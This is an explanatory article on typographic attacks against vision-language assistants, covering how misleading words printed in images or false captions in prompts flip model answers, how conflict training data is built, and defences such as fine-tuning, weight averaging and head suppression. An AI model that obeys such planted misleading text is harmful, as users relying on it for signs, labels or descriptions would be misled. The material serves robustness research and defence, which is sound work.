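# Fine-tuning vision-language assistants on synthetic text–image conflict data

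## What goes wrong when words and pictures disagree, and what would count as a fix?

A vision-language assistant is a chat model that takes images and text and answers in text. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) gave one such model, the open LLaVA-1.5-7B, an ordinary photograph of a computer monitor with the words "Remote Control" added, and asked what object the picture showed. The model answered "remote control".

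Misleading words placed inside an image are called a typographic attack. Text dominance is the wider tendency to follow written words over visual evidence when the two disagree. One proposed remedy is to train the assistant further on synthetic conflict data. Developers produce thousands of inputs in which the words support one answer and the scene supports another, label each with the right answer, and adjust the model until it gives that answer. But people also use assistants to read road signs, medicine labels, invoices and charts, and an assistant that has learned to disregard words is of little use for this.

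### How words reach the answer

An assistant has three main parts. The vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns the picture into numerical features. The connector converts those features into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model receives them as tokens, the units in which it handles text (usually words or pieces of words), and writes its answer one token at a time. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, describe the common layout as a single sequence of tokens from the image, any accompanying text, and the question.

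Within the language model, attention heads control how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A head scores every earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to one, so more weight on a caption leaves less for the picture, at least within that head.

Words in the prompt enter this sequence directly. Words in the pixels take a longer way round, because the encoder has to pick up the letter shapes and the connector has to carry them across before the language model can use them as words. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the point at which this happens. They took photographs containing signs, labels and screens, made copies with the text painted out, and compared the model's internal activity on the two versions. They then removed the directions in which the activity differed, one layer at a time, to see where reading broke down.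 In Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that feeds visual features into several layers of the language model, reading accuracy fell most when they intervened about halfway through the network. In Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, which insert all visual tokens at the start, the sensitive layers came early. (The exact layer moved from one test set to another, and the models were small, at 2 to 8 billion parameters.)

The effect on the models' other abilities matters more here. Removing Qwen3-VL-4B's reading directions raised its object-counting score from 91.4% to 95.7% and lowered its spatial score by only two points. The same kind of removal cut InternVL3.5's spatial score from 69.2% to 25.0%. Reading can therefore be removed with fairly little damage to the rest of vision in some models but not in others. This is a reason to expect the side effects of any text-suppressing treatment to vary by model.

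The two routes also seem to share machinery inside the language model. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, the attention heads that transcribe printed words overlap with those that copy and retrieve text in general. Training aimed at printed words could therefore also change how a model treats captions, though experiments would have to show whether the change is useful.

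### Three kinds of conflict

Published work uses "conflict" for at least three situations, and results from one do not transfer automatically to the others.

**Words in the image that conflict with the scene.** *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,162 photographs of an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word on it, asking them to choose between the object and the word. LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 97.5% when the note was blank and 58.4% when it had a word on it. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 99.3% to 91.1%, and GPT-4o lost less than three points. Adding the same words to the photographs digitally had much the same effect on these assistants, which is somewhat encouraging for training on computer-made examples.

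Street signs are harder to judge than a sticky note beside a clock, because they are normally good evidence of where a photograph was taken. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the signs in 5,111 scenes and asked 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for the coordinates. Signs naming a place on another continent raised the median error from 282 km to 1,347 km. When the false sign named a place that a map service could find, between 6.5% and 20.1% of guesses, depending on the model, landed within 50 km of that place. Some of these signs might fool a person too, so the figures should not be read as purely the kind of error in the monitor example. They do show that printed words still influenced models much stronger than LLaVA.

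In one type of conflict, the image is unaltered but the prompt includes a false statement about it, such as a caption, a retrieved passage or a remark from the user. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, January 2026) provides the most quoted recent figure, an average drop in accuracy of 48.2% across 11 models after a single misleading message.

Researchers began with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all 11 models answered correctly, so every model started at 100%. For each question, they picked a plausible wrong option and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages supporting it in four styles: bare repetition, a seemingly logical case, a claim of expertise, and an emotional appeal. In the "logical" message about a photograph of a bird in flight, Gemini wrote that the bird was perched, citing its folded wings and the absence of motion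 blur. After one such message, the models' average score was 51.7%.

Individual models varied widely around that average. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84.6% of its answers and GPT-4o-mini kept 16.3%. GPT-4o kept at least 79.6% under three of the styles but only 26.4% under plain repetition, which looks more like deference to an insistent user than trust in written evidence. Zhang and colleagues switched off the models' "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The study is good evidence that false text in a prompt can overturn answers a model would otherwise get right, but weaker evidence about how often current assistants fail in ordinary use. It includes no attacked images.

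Conflict can include any evidence against what the model already "believes", meaning the associations fixed in its weights during training. A model trained on thousands of pictures of ordinary kitchens may misdescribe a strange one even when the input contains no misleading text. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, varied the picture, the commonsense expectation and the accompanying text separately, so their effects can be distinguished. GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% on questions about odd images with no added text, and 7.9% when a false sentence endorsed the commonsense answer. On ordinary photographs, where expectation and picture agree, a false sentence lowered its score from 64.0% to 39.1%. The false text did harm in both settings, but most of the failure on odd images occurred even without it.

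Two other results from the same study suggest that the 7.9% figure does not generalize. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original false sentences, and when GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the odd images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. The other five models did better on odd images with the original false sentence than with the image alone, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the sentence, because the prompt containing it also included an instruction to prioritize the picture.

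Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, dispute that there is a general bias towards text. They gave 13 models passages that contradicted what each model answered from memory, either as typed text or as a picture of the same text. Several models, most clearly Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed the picture more readily. When a typed passage and a pictured one contradicted each other, swapping their order reversed the overall preference in 8 of the 13 models on one dataset and 6 on the other. This is a problem for any claim that models simply favour typed text, but it doesn't settle whether models favour words over a depicted scene, because both formats consist of words. The order effect also means that a study of conflict should vary the order of its inputs before drawing conclusions about preference.

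### Measuring the pull of text

Accuracy shows that a model went wrong without showing what drew it there. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, the study that coined the phrase "blind faith in text", introduced a measure for this, the text preference ratio. The model answers each question three times: from the image alone, from the text alone, and from both together. Only the questions on which the first two answers differ count. Among these, let $p_{\text{txt}}$ be the share where the combined answer matches the text-only answer and $p_{\text{img}}$ the share where it matches the image-only answer. Then

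$$\text{text preference ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

Suppose the two single-source answers differ on 800 questions out of 1,000. Given both sources, the model gives the text-based answer on 480 of those, the image-based answer on 240, and a different answer on the remaining 80. The ratio is 480 / (480 + 240), or about 67%. It excludes those 80 questions and the 200 on which the single-source answers agree.

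The same ratio can be roughly calculated from figures that Pan and colleagues report. Their Qwen3 model answered 85.4% of questions correctly from the image alone. With contradictory text added, 47.25% of its answers matched the image and 42.2% matched the text, a ratio of about 47%. When the image was also heavily blurred, 3.2% matched the image and 84.65% matched the text, a ratio of about 96%. These ratios are approximate because the study scored answers against the correct answer for each source, not against the model's own answer when given only that source. Some of the shift toward the text is sensible, since a blurred image is worse evidence. But the model could still answer 65.1% of the questions from the blurred image alone, so it was ignoring a good deal of usable visual information.

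The ratio doesn't account for whether the text is true. Following a correct caption is not a fault, so a high ratio indicates a failing only when the text is false. The ratio can also be low even when accuracy has dropped sharply. With false text, Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of just 29% on a set of everyday photographs, but its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 50.8% because many of its answers matched neither the text nor the image. A low ratio after training should therefore be reported together with accuracy.

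### What the training does

Most of the attempts to fix text dominance use supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The developer supplies an image, a question and the correct answer, and the training procedure nudges the model's weights so that the correct answer becomes more probable. Formally it minimises

$$-\sum_{n} \log p(y_n \mid \text{image}, \text{text}, \text{question}, y_{<n}),$$

where $y_n$ is the $n$-th token of the correct answer and $y_{<n}$ the tokens before it. For the monitor photograph the target would be "computer monitor".

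Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 correction to it needs 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000, which is under 1% as many. Waseda and colleagues used rank 16 and a single pass over 16,000 examples, a modest amount of training for the field.

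The formula rewards the right answer however the model arrives at it. A model can learn to say "computer monitor" either by weighing the object against the words and finding the words irrelevant to the question, or by no longer reading the words at all. If every training example contains a misleading word and none contains a useful one, both solutions fit the data equally well.

### The two-sided test

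A fix must therefore raise accuracy on object questions about attacked images without lowering accuracy on text questions. An object question asks what the picture depicts, while a text question can be answered only by reading words in the picture.

Some invented scores show why the first number is not enough.

| Invented scores (%) | Object questions, attacked images | Text questions, clean images |
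|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 80 |
| Model A | 96 | 35 |
| Model B | 90 | 80 |

Model A looks better on the first column alone, but it has lost more than half of its ability to read. Averaging the scores does not reliably expose this loss. On a test with nine object questions for every text question, Model A still scores higher than Model B, 89.9 to 89.0. Software that blots out every word before the assistant receives the picture could produce a similar result without any training.

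Waseda and colleagues observed this failure in a version of LLaVA that they trained only on object questions about attacked images. The model identified a monitor correctly, but when asked a question whose answer was the printed word "iMac", it replied "computer monitor". Their benchmark, RIO-Bench, tests for this by asking object and text questions about the same scenes, each with and without an attack. Asking text questions about attacked images as well as clean ones is useful because a model that reads a lone word perfectly may still choose the wrong word when the image contains two.

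For false descriptions beside the image, the second half of the test has to change slightly. Training could make a model worse at using true captions or documents, so the test should also supply accurate text and check that the model's answers still improve with it. The test should likewise check that the model still uses genuine signs in street scenes. When those signs were removed, all 20 of Li and colleagues' models got worse at working out where photographs were taken, so even a question that doesn't mention words can depend on reading them.

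The "must not fall" condition also needs some tolerance. RIO-Bench has 3,166 validation questions of each type, and at an accuracy near 80% the sampling error on one such score is roughly plus or minus 1.4 points. A one-point drop after training may therefore be sampling error, but a ten-point drop is a real loss, regardless of any change in the robustness score.

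## How is conflict training data made?

Printing a wrong word on a photograph is easier than making sure that the question still has one right answer and that the model can't find it through a shortcut. RIO-Bench, which Waseda and colleagues built to ask object and text questions about the same scenes, includes both training and test data. Their paper gives the fullest published account of how to make this kind of data.

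### From one photograph to eleven items

The recipe starts from TextVQA, a public collection of photographs with questions about the writing in them, such as "what numbers are on the signs?" The photographs come from Open Images, a larger dataset that lists the objects in each picture. Each photograph therefore has both human answers to a reading question and a list of the objects in it. The benchmark is built around this overlap, which allows object questions and text questions to be asked about the same photograph. If the object questions came from photographs of animals and the text questions from photographs of shop fronts, a model could learn to read text only when the picture shows a shop front.

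TextVQA often has several questions for one photograph. Waseda and colleagues kept one each, which left 21,953 photographs for training.

To write an object question, the software first picks the right answer from the labels that Open Images lists for the image. It drops any general label that a more specific one makes redundant (for example, "animal" if "cat" is also listed) and favours specific labels over broad ones. It then takes the label that gets the highest score from CLIP, a model that rates how well a phrase matches an image. For one street scene, "traffic sign" scores 0.30, "sky" 0.24 and "tree" 0.18, so the answer is "traffic sign".

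The wrong answers come from the Open Images class hierarchy, a tree of object names. The software samples one label with the same parent as the right answer (hard), one with the same grandparent (medium) and one from a more distant branch (easy). For the traffic sign, these are "fire hydrant", "house" and "boy". The software excludes every label on the photograph's list and all their subtypes, so it won't offer a particular kind of traffic sign as a wrong answer. It can't exclude an object that is in the picture but missing from the list.

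One of the three wrong labels then becomes the attack word. The software prints it in DejaVu Sans, 24 to 32 pixels high, in one of eight colours and at a random position. If the position overlaps existing text, the software tries another, up to 100 times.

Text questions need a different method because an open-ended question has no ready-made list of wrong answers. Llama-3, an open language model from Meta, writes a wrong answer instead. The prompt specifies one to three words that belong to the same category as the correct answers, contradict them and don't overlap with them. For the street scene, where the correct numbers are 617 and 619, Llama-3 wrote "300".

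A false number pasted over the true one would make the question unanswerable, so the software has to control the distance between them. It finds the words that hold the answer by comparing the accepted answers with the writing in the photograph, first exactly and then loosely, and falls back on the largest block of text if nothing matches. It then lays a 7 × 7 grid over the image and computes, for each cell that doesn't overlap those words,

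$$d = \frac{\text{shortest corner-to-corner distance between the added word and the answer}}{\text{length of the image diagonal}}$$

An overlapping cell gets a distance of zero. The software sorts the cells by distance and discards the nearest third, where the added word often makes the question ambiguous even for people. It uses the middle third for hard attacks and the farthest third for easy ones.

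The street scene now yields four combinations of question and image:

| | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Object question: "Which object is present in the image?" | Target: traffic sign | "Fire hydrant" added. Target: traffic sign |
| Text question: "what numbers are on the signs?" | Target: 617, 619 | "300" added. Target: 617, 619 |

The object question comes in two formats, multiple choice and open-ended, each with a clean image and three levels of attack. The text question is always open-ended and has a clean image and two levels of attack. That makes eleven items per photograph, or 241,483 in the training half.

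Each training run used only 16,000 of the generated questions. For ignore-text training (IT-RT), Waseda and colleagues used object questions about attacked images, half multiple choice and half open-ended. For read-or-ignore training (RIO-RT), they used 8,000 object questions and 8,000 text questions, all about images with hard attacks. They describe the benchmark as very efficient to build, and generating the questions takes negligible time on an ordinary processor, so a developer with another doubly labelled photo collection could probably copy the method with little effort.

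### How RIO-Bench scores answers

Multiple-choice questions are scored by accuracy, with 25% expected from guessing. For text questions, the benchmark compares the model's answer with those of ten people, leaving out each person in turn and averaging the results. In each round, an answer that at least three of the remaining nine people gave earns full marks, and rarer answers earn a fraction. For example, six people read the watch in one sample photograph as 5:41 and two read it as 8:00, so a model that answers "8:00" scores 0.6. Text accuracy doesn't distinguish errors caused by the added word from errors in perceiving the image.

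Open-ended object answers are harder to score, because a model may write "road sign" where the label is "traffic sign". CLIP can compare two phrases as well as a phrase and an image, so the benchmark uses it to rank all the Open Images class names by similarity to the model's answer. The score, called Robust-CLIP-Match, is

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{a true label is in the top five}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{the attack word is in the top five}]$$

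where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it doesn't. A model that names the sign and nothing like a hydrant gets 1. One that lists both will probably get 0, and one that names only the hydrant gets −1.

The subtraction directly measures the text's influence, but it can also lower the scores of correct answers. Hard attack words are similar in meaning to the right label, so CLIP may place the two names near each other. If "fire hydrant" comes fifth in the ranking for the answer "traffic sign", a perfect answer scores 0. This probably explains part of why Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after RIO-RT, chose the right option on 99.2% of hard multiple-choice attacks but had an open-ended score of 44.2 on hard attacks and 58.4 on medium ones. It is safer to compare models at the same attack level than to compare scores across levels.

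### What each choice teaches

Related attack words make a harder test than random ones. Before any training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 71.5% of object questions correctly with an easy attack word and 58.0% with a hard one. Related words should also make better training data, because a model trained on random words could learn to ignore only words that look out of place, which would not help it with "fire hydrant" in a street scene. On text questions, the added word's distance from the answer mattered much less. The same model scored 78.9% when the word was far from the answer and 77.4% when it was at middle distance.

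The look of the added words may matter more than the paper acknowledges. Its general description says all attacks use the same random colours and sizes, but its account of the text questions specifies white letters with a black outline, scaled to the height of the image. If the second description is accurate, a model could answer every attacked text question in the training set by ignoring white text with a black outline and reading the rest. Object attacks could also be recognisable, even with random colours, because they are all in DejaVu Sans, a font few shop signs use.

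*Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models which read text almost perfectly were poor at describing its appearance. LoRA training on a small synthetic set improved an open model substantially, except on font style (as distinct from font family, size and colour). The study tested whether models could name a font or size, not whether they used it to decide what to read. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model won't learn to detect a fixed overlay style during fine-tuning, and varying the font would take very little effort.

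The wording of the questions is another cue. In RIO-Bench, all multiple-choice object questions begin "Which object is present in the image?", and all open-ended ones use a single sentence too. The text questions vary because people wrote them for TextVQA. A model could therefore score well in all four cells of the table by learning to ignore words in the image when given either stock sentence and to read them otherwise. This would help little with "can this car proceed?", where whether to read depends on the scene.

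Multiple-choice questions have a weakness, because the attack word is always one of the four options and always wrong. A model can rule out the option printed in the picture and choose among the other three. In a hard attack, the printed word is also the wrong option most similar to the right answer, so ruling it out removes the most likely mistake. Open-ended questions have no options to rule out, but a model could still learn never to repeat an added word.

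There is some sign that this happened. Four of the six models that Waseda and colleagues trained with RIO-RT scored 1.2 to 1.5 points higher on hard multiple-choice questions when the images were attacked than when they were clean, although a misleading word should not help. The striking-out trick would explain this, but so would the training sample, which contains no clean images and so leaves the models slightly better practised on attacked ones.

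Both explanations point to the same gap in the data. Every image in both runs has an added word, and that word is never true. Developers could fill the gap by including images without added words and by sometimes printing the correct label. In a four-option question, each option has a one-in-four chance of being correct before the model looks at the picture, so a printed option that is correct in 25% of examples carries no information, and the best policy is to ignore it. If the printed option is never correct, the best policy is to read it and reject it, and if it is correct in 60% of examples, the best policy is to give it some weight. Whatever share they choose, developers are deciding how far the model should trust what it reads.

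### Who decides that the picture is right?

For every object question in RIO-Bench, the software selects an incorrect word to add to the picture, so the correct answer always matches what the picture shows. Outside the dataset, words are often better evidence than appearance. A label shows whether the white powder in a kitchen jar is salt or sugar, a packet tells a pharmacist which of many similar tablets it contains, and a name badge identifies someone more reliably than a stranger's guess from their face. A model that has learned to follow appearance whenever it conflicts with text will get these cases wrong.

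The text questions partly correct this. One sample photograph shows a bottle, with the question "what kind of beer is this?" The object is recognizable as a bottle from its shape, but the print identifies the beer as an ale, which is the answer seven of ten people gave. So the dataset includes cases where the model can use printed words to identify something.

The attacked version of such a question has two printed claims about the same beer, one on the label and one generated by Llama-3, and the target answer is the one on the label. The developer knows which words came with the photograph, but the model has to infer this from their position and appearance. With an overlay it usually can, because the false words float over the scene while the true ones curve around the glass. A false label glued onto the bottle would remove those clues. The recipe isn't designed to produce such an image,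 and the right target answer for one isn't obvious. A careful person might say that the label reads "lager" but the beer looks too dark for one. RIO-Bench has no way to reward that answer or "I can't tell".

Developers who pair an image with false text also have to decide which source the answer should follow. When they have GPT-4o write a false description of an unedited photograph, the photograph is correct by construction. They face the same decision when they create a conflict by editing the photograph and keeping the question.

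Any labeling rule will produce some wrong labels. Llama-3's phrase must contradict the accepted answers, but a beer that most people called an ale might also be a stout, and "stout" printed on the picture would then be true. Reusing the original answer as the label can also be wrong if the question doesn't specify where to look. Adding "300" to the sky doesn't change the answer to "what numbers are on the signs?", but an added word is part of a complete answer to "what does it say?", so a model that reports it is reading correctly.

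The sample sheets in the paper also contain errors. The accepted objects for two bottles include "Surfboard", and "what kind of beer is this?" appears under five of the six sample scenes, including the watch and a sports shirt with the number 22. The repetition suggests a mistake in preparing the figures rather than in the data, but a developer planning to train on the set should check a few hundred items by hand. Scattered errors probably do little harm to a model trained on one pass through 16,000 examples, but a consistent error is worse because the model learns it as a rule.

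### Do overlays behave like real writing?

Westerhoff and colleagues designed SCAM to directly compare digital overlays, which are convenient, with the paper and ink that an attacker in the street uses. Nine people, each with a different smartphone, took the 1,162 photographs indoors and outdoors, covering 660 kinds of object and 206 words handwritten on sticky notes. The researchers made clean copies by painting over the writing in the colour of the note, and synthetic copies by putting the same word back in the Roboto font, matching the colour of the ink.

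| Accuracy (%) | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 94.6 |

For most of these assistants, the two scores differ by no more than about three points, and neither kind of writing is consistently harder. Gemma 3 12B is the exception, with a gap of nearly 13 points. The study's 99 CLIP-type models, which match images to phrases and do not chat, lost an average of 26 points to handwriting and 36 to digitally overlaid words.

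Handwritten and digital words fooled the models at similar rates, but often on different photographs. Across the eleven assistants, the handwritten word fooled the model on an average of 325 photographs and the digital word on 297, but only 201 photographs were in both groups. Nearly two in five of the successful handwritten attacks therefore failed when the word was typed. Some of that is noise, since a nearly undecided model can switch its answer over a trivial change. Still, Westerhoff and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic attacks closely mirror real ones holds better for a model's overall error rate than for which pictures will fool it.

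SCAM's synthetic words are also more realistic than RIO-Bench's. They replace handwriting on a real piece of paper and keep the original ink colour, whereas RIO-Bench prints words across sky, walls and faces. SCAM's comparison therefore supports using a typed font in place of handwriting, but it doesn't test text that floats over a scene. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that the CLIP-type models' accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture. RIO-Bench's object attacks are 24 to 32 pixels high whatever the size of the photograph, so they are relatively small in large ones. SCAM covers only English words and two-option questions.

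Image-editing models can now add text that looks like part of the scene. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a test set in which Qwen-Image-Edit added text to ImageNet photographs in seven styles, including neon signs, street signs, billboards and engraved metal plates. These styles are closer to the text in city photographs than DejaVu Sans or a sticky note is. But unlike an overlay, which changes only the pixels under the letters, an editing model may alter other parts of the picture, which weakens the comparison with the clean image.

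All of SCAM's results come from models that had no special training against attacks, which limits what the results imply for training data. Typed and handwritten words may fool such a model equally often because it reads both. After training on thousands of typed examples, the same model may have learned to disregard only words with crisp edges and flat colour, in which case a handwritten sticky note would still fool it.

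## What do earlier and cheaper fixes achieve?

The earliest evidence that training on typed words can protect a model against real notes comes from CLIP, the model that RIO-Bench uses to match phrases with pictures. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, which convert a photograph and each candidate label, such as "an image of a cat" or "an image of a dog", into lists of numbers. CLIP then picks the label whose numbers are most similar to the photograph's. Sticking a note that says "dog" on a cat moves the photograph's numbers towards the wrong label. LLaVA and many later assistants use CLIP's image encoder, so a fix to CLIP might help them too.

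### Averaging old and new weights

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, proposed a two-step repair called PAINT. They printed wrong class names on photographs from SUN397, a collection of labelled scenes, and fine-tuned CLIP to give the right label anyway. They then averaged the weights from before and after this training:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

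Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully tuned one. The second step is there because fine-tuning often causes forgetting, where a network loses accuracy on tasks it could already do.

A simplified example shows how averaging the weights can limit forgetting. Suppose error on the old tasks is lowest at the original weights and grows with the square of the distance from them, and error on the new task behaves the same way around the tuned weights. Halfway between the two, at α = 0.5, the model has a quarter of the forgetting that full fine-tuning causes (0.5² = 0.25). It also still has a quarter of the new-task error that full fine-tuning removes, so it keeps three quarters of the gain.

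Real networks are less tidy, but averaging still works here because the tuned model started from the original and its weights have not moved far. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one. Ilharco and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed larger models proportionally less, and that averaging also worked better on them. Stopping the training early, or penalising movement away from the original weights, gave a similar range of trade-offs. Averaging is more practical because a developer can try many values of α after a single training run.

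For a realistic test, the researchers stuck notes on objects and took 110 photographs. A large CLIP model's accuracy on these rose by 41 points, although the words in its training images were all computer-printed and its training classes included none of the test objects. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, fell by less than one point. With only 110 photographs, the sampling error on a single score can reach about nine points, far too little to explain the gain. So, at least for CLIP, training on overlaid text can also improve resistance to real notes in photographs.

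However, the ImageNet score is a poor measure of reading. PAINT picks the α that gives the best average accuracy across the new task and a task the developer wants to protect, which here was ImageNet. Ilharco and colleagues protected other tasks in their general experiments, but these also used pictures labelled by what they show. A developer could protect a reading test instead. Without one, PAINT can select a model that has largely stopped reading.

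### Repairs that leave most of CLIP alone

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau tried a smaller change in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (2022). They learned a projection, a matrix that maps CLIP's features to new ones. Waseda and colleagues say the projection is meant to remove the features that carry text.

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, instead learned a single artificial word to put in front of every class name. They trained it on ImageNet photographs with wrong class names printed at random positions, much as in PAINT. The method changes only the labels that CLIP compares with the picture and leaves the image encoder as it was. It therefore takes little compute, but it works only with models that choose from a list of class names, which an assistant answering an open question doesn't have.

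In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry word information and switched them off, without any gradient training. CLIP's image encoder splits a picture into patches and combines information from them into a summary called the class token, which CLIP compares with the labels. To find the heads, the researchers printed words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much attention each head gave the patches with words when updating the class token. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, gave those patches far more attention than the rest did.

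The researchers then went down the list from the most text-focused head. They switched a head off if this improved accuracy on attacked images, skipped it if it didn't, and stopped once accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs had fallen by a full point (or after ten skips in a row). In a large CLIP model, ViT-L, this removed 29 of 288 heads. The work, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares the result with Defense-Prefix on the same model:

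| Accuracy of CLIP ViT-L (%) | Unrepaired | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes, 1,000 photographs | 54.4 | 62.2 | 71.0 |
| Real notes, 180 photographs | 50.6 | 82.8 | 60.6 |
| Real notes, 110 photographs | 61.8 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| Clean objects (ImageNet-100) | 79.8 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Clean food photographs | 90.5 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Clean aircraft photographs | 36.4 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

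Dyslexify does better on the largest set of attacks, but Defense-Prefix does better by 22 points on the middle-sized one, which is a reason for caution about any defence tested on only one collection of sticky-note attacks. On clean photographs, both appear to lose little accuracy, apart from a few points on aircraft.

These fixes appear to do no harm because classification tests only require naming the depicted object, which takes no reading. Dyslexify's search has the same limitation. It checks accuracy on clean objects after every step, which protects object recognition but not heads that are useful only for reading.

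Hufe and colleagues did measure the loss separately. They gave CLIP models pictures of single words and had them pick the right word from a short list. After the repair, ViT-L's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.5%, and across five model sizes and two list lengths the drop was between 8 and 30 points. They conclude that the repaired models are unsuitable wherever reading is useful and recommend them for other uses, such as classifying skin lesions. On one set of lesion photographs with misleading labels added, Dyslexify raised the classifier's accuracy from 62.1% to 81.4%, and accuracy on clean photographs stayed about the same.

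Even for these uses, a cruder method may be enough. Hufe and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf text detector on each picture and blurred the text it found. On attacked ImageNet photographs, this raised ViT-L's accuracy from 51.9% to 75.1%, compared with 72.2% for Dyslexify, and it beat Dyslexify at all five model sizes. Accuracy on clean photographs changed by at most 0.3 points. However, the detector has to run on every picture, while Dyslexify needs no extra computation once someone has found the heads.

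### From CLIP to assistants

Dyslexify also doesn't transfer directly to most assistants. It stops certain attention heads from writing to the class token, but LLaVA and similar models also pass the image patches to the language model, and those patches still contain the words. Hufe and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, dealt with this by setting the output of the text-focused heads to zero for every patch. They report that several assistants did substantially better on attacked RIO-Bench questions. Their formal goal is to find the smallest set of heads whose removal keeps errors low on both attacked and clean images, counting the depicted object as the right answer in both cases. Like Dyslexify's search, this goal includes no requirement to preserve the model's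 ability to read text.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, a later paper from the same group, suppresses a suspect head only when its response to a picture is well above its normal response to pictures without text. Hufe and colleagues had noticed a similar signal in a small CLIP model, whose most text-focused head paid more attention to pictures that contained writing, including incidental writing such as watermarks. Suppressing the heads all the time improves accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% but lowers accuracy on clean pictures by up to 1%. The conditional version reduces that loss to nearly zero.

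This interferes less with pictures that contain no writing, but it does not make the model use text selectively. A misleading sticky note and a street sign that the user wants read would both trigger the suppression. CLIP's image encoder receives only the picture, so a repair inside it can respond to the presence of text but not to whether the text is needed to answer the question. A selective fix has to act in a part of the system that has access to the question.

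### Asking for a description first

The easiest fix is to change the prompt. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, argued that printed words mislead assistants by drawing attention away from the rest of the picture, and that a fuller prompt can draw it back. In their strongest version, the model first describes the picture's colours, shapes and composition in detail, then adds whatever it missed, and then answers. The answer can therefore draw on the written description as well as the image.

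They tested this on 1,570 pictures with questions about objects, colours, counts and everyday reasoning, each with a wrong answer printed on the image. LLaVA-1.5 had scored 42.3 points lower on these than on the clean versions. The two-stage description cut the gap to 18.2 points, while just telling the model to focus on the visuals cut it only to 31.6.

Waseda and colleagues repeated the method on RIO-Bench and so measured what it did to reading as well.

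| Accuracy (%) | Object questions, attacked: normal prompt | Describe first | Text questions, clean: normal prompt | Describe first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7 | 71.4 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.3 | 78.7 | 54.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.9 | 76.1 | 84.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4 | 64.0 | 84.0 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 59.2 | 73.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 51.3 | 57.6 | 72.3 | 71.1 |

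The object scores are for multiple-choice questions, averaged over the three levels of attack. With the prompt, four of the six models improved by 6 to 15 points and two got worse. The two Qwen models, which had the best reading scores without the prompt, lost 12 or 13 points on clean text questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the prompt lowered reading accuracy by more than it raised object accuracy. The model's accuracy on text questions also fell when the picture contained a false word, from 78.1% to 68.4%.

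Qwen3-VL-8B's results are puzzling because the prompt lowered its accuracy on attacked multiple-choice questions but left its accuracy on clean ones essentially unchanged (96.1% and 96.2%). On open-ended object questions, its score under attack rose slightly, from 29.4 to 31.8. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the same split more strongly, losing a little on multiple choice and rising from 35.3 to 43.9 on open-ended questions. One possible explanation is that the description sometimes repeats the printed word, so the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question appears three times, in the picture, in the model's own description and among the options. Checking the descriptions would settle this fairly easily.

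Llama-3.2-Vision is the only model whose reading improved, and the improvement didn't carry over to other material. Its average on four other tests, covering diagrams, charts, documents and infographics, fell from 53.6% to 39.4%, mostly because its diagram score fell from 46.3% to 9.7%. RIO-Bench scores answers to its text questions by matching them against answers people wrote, so the extra step may have changed how Llama phrased its answers more than how well it read.

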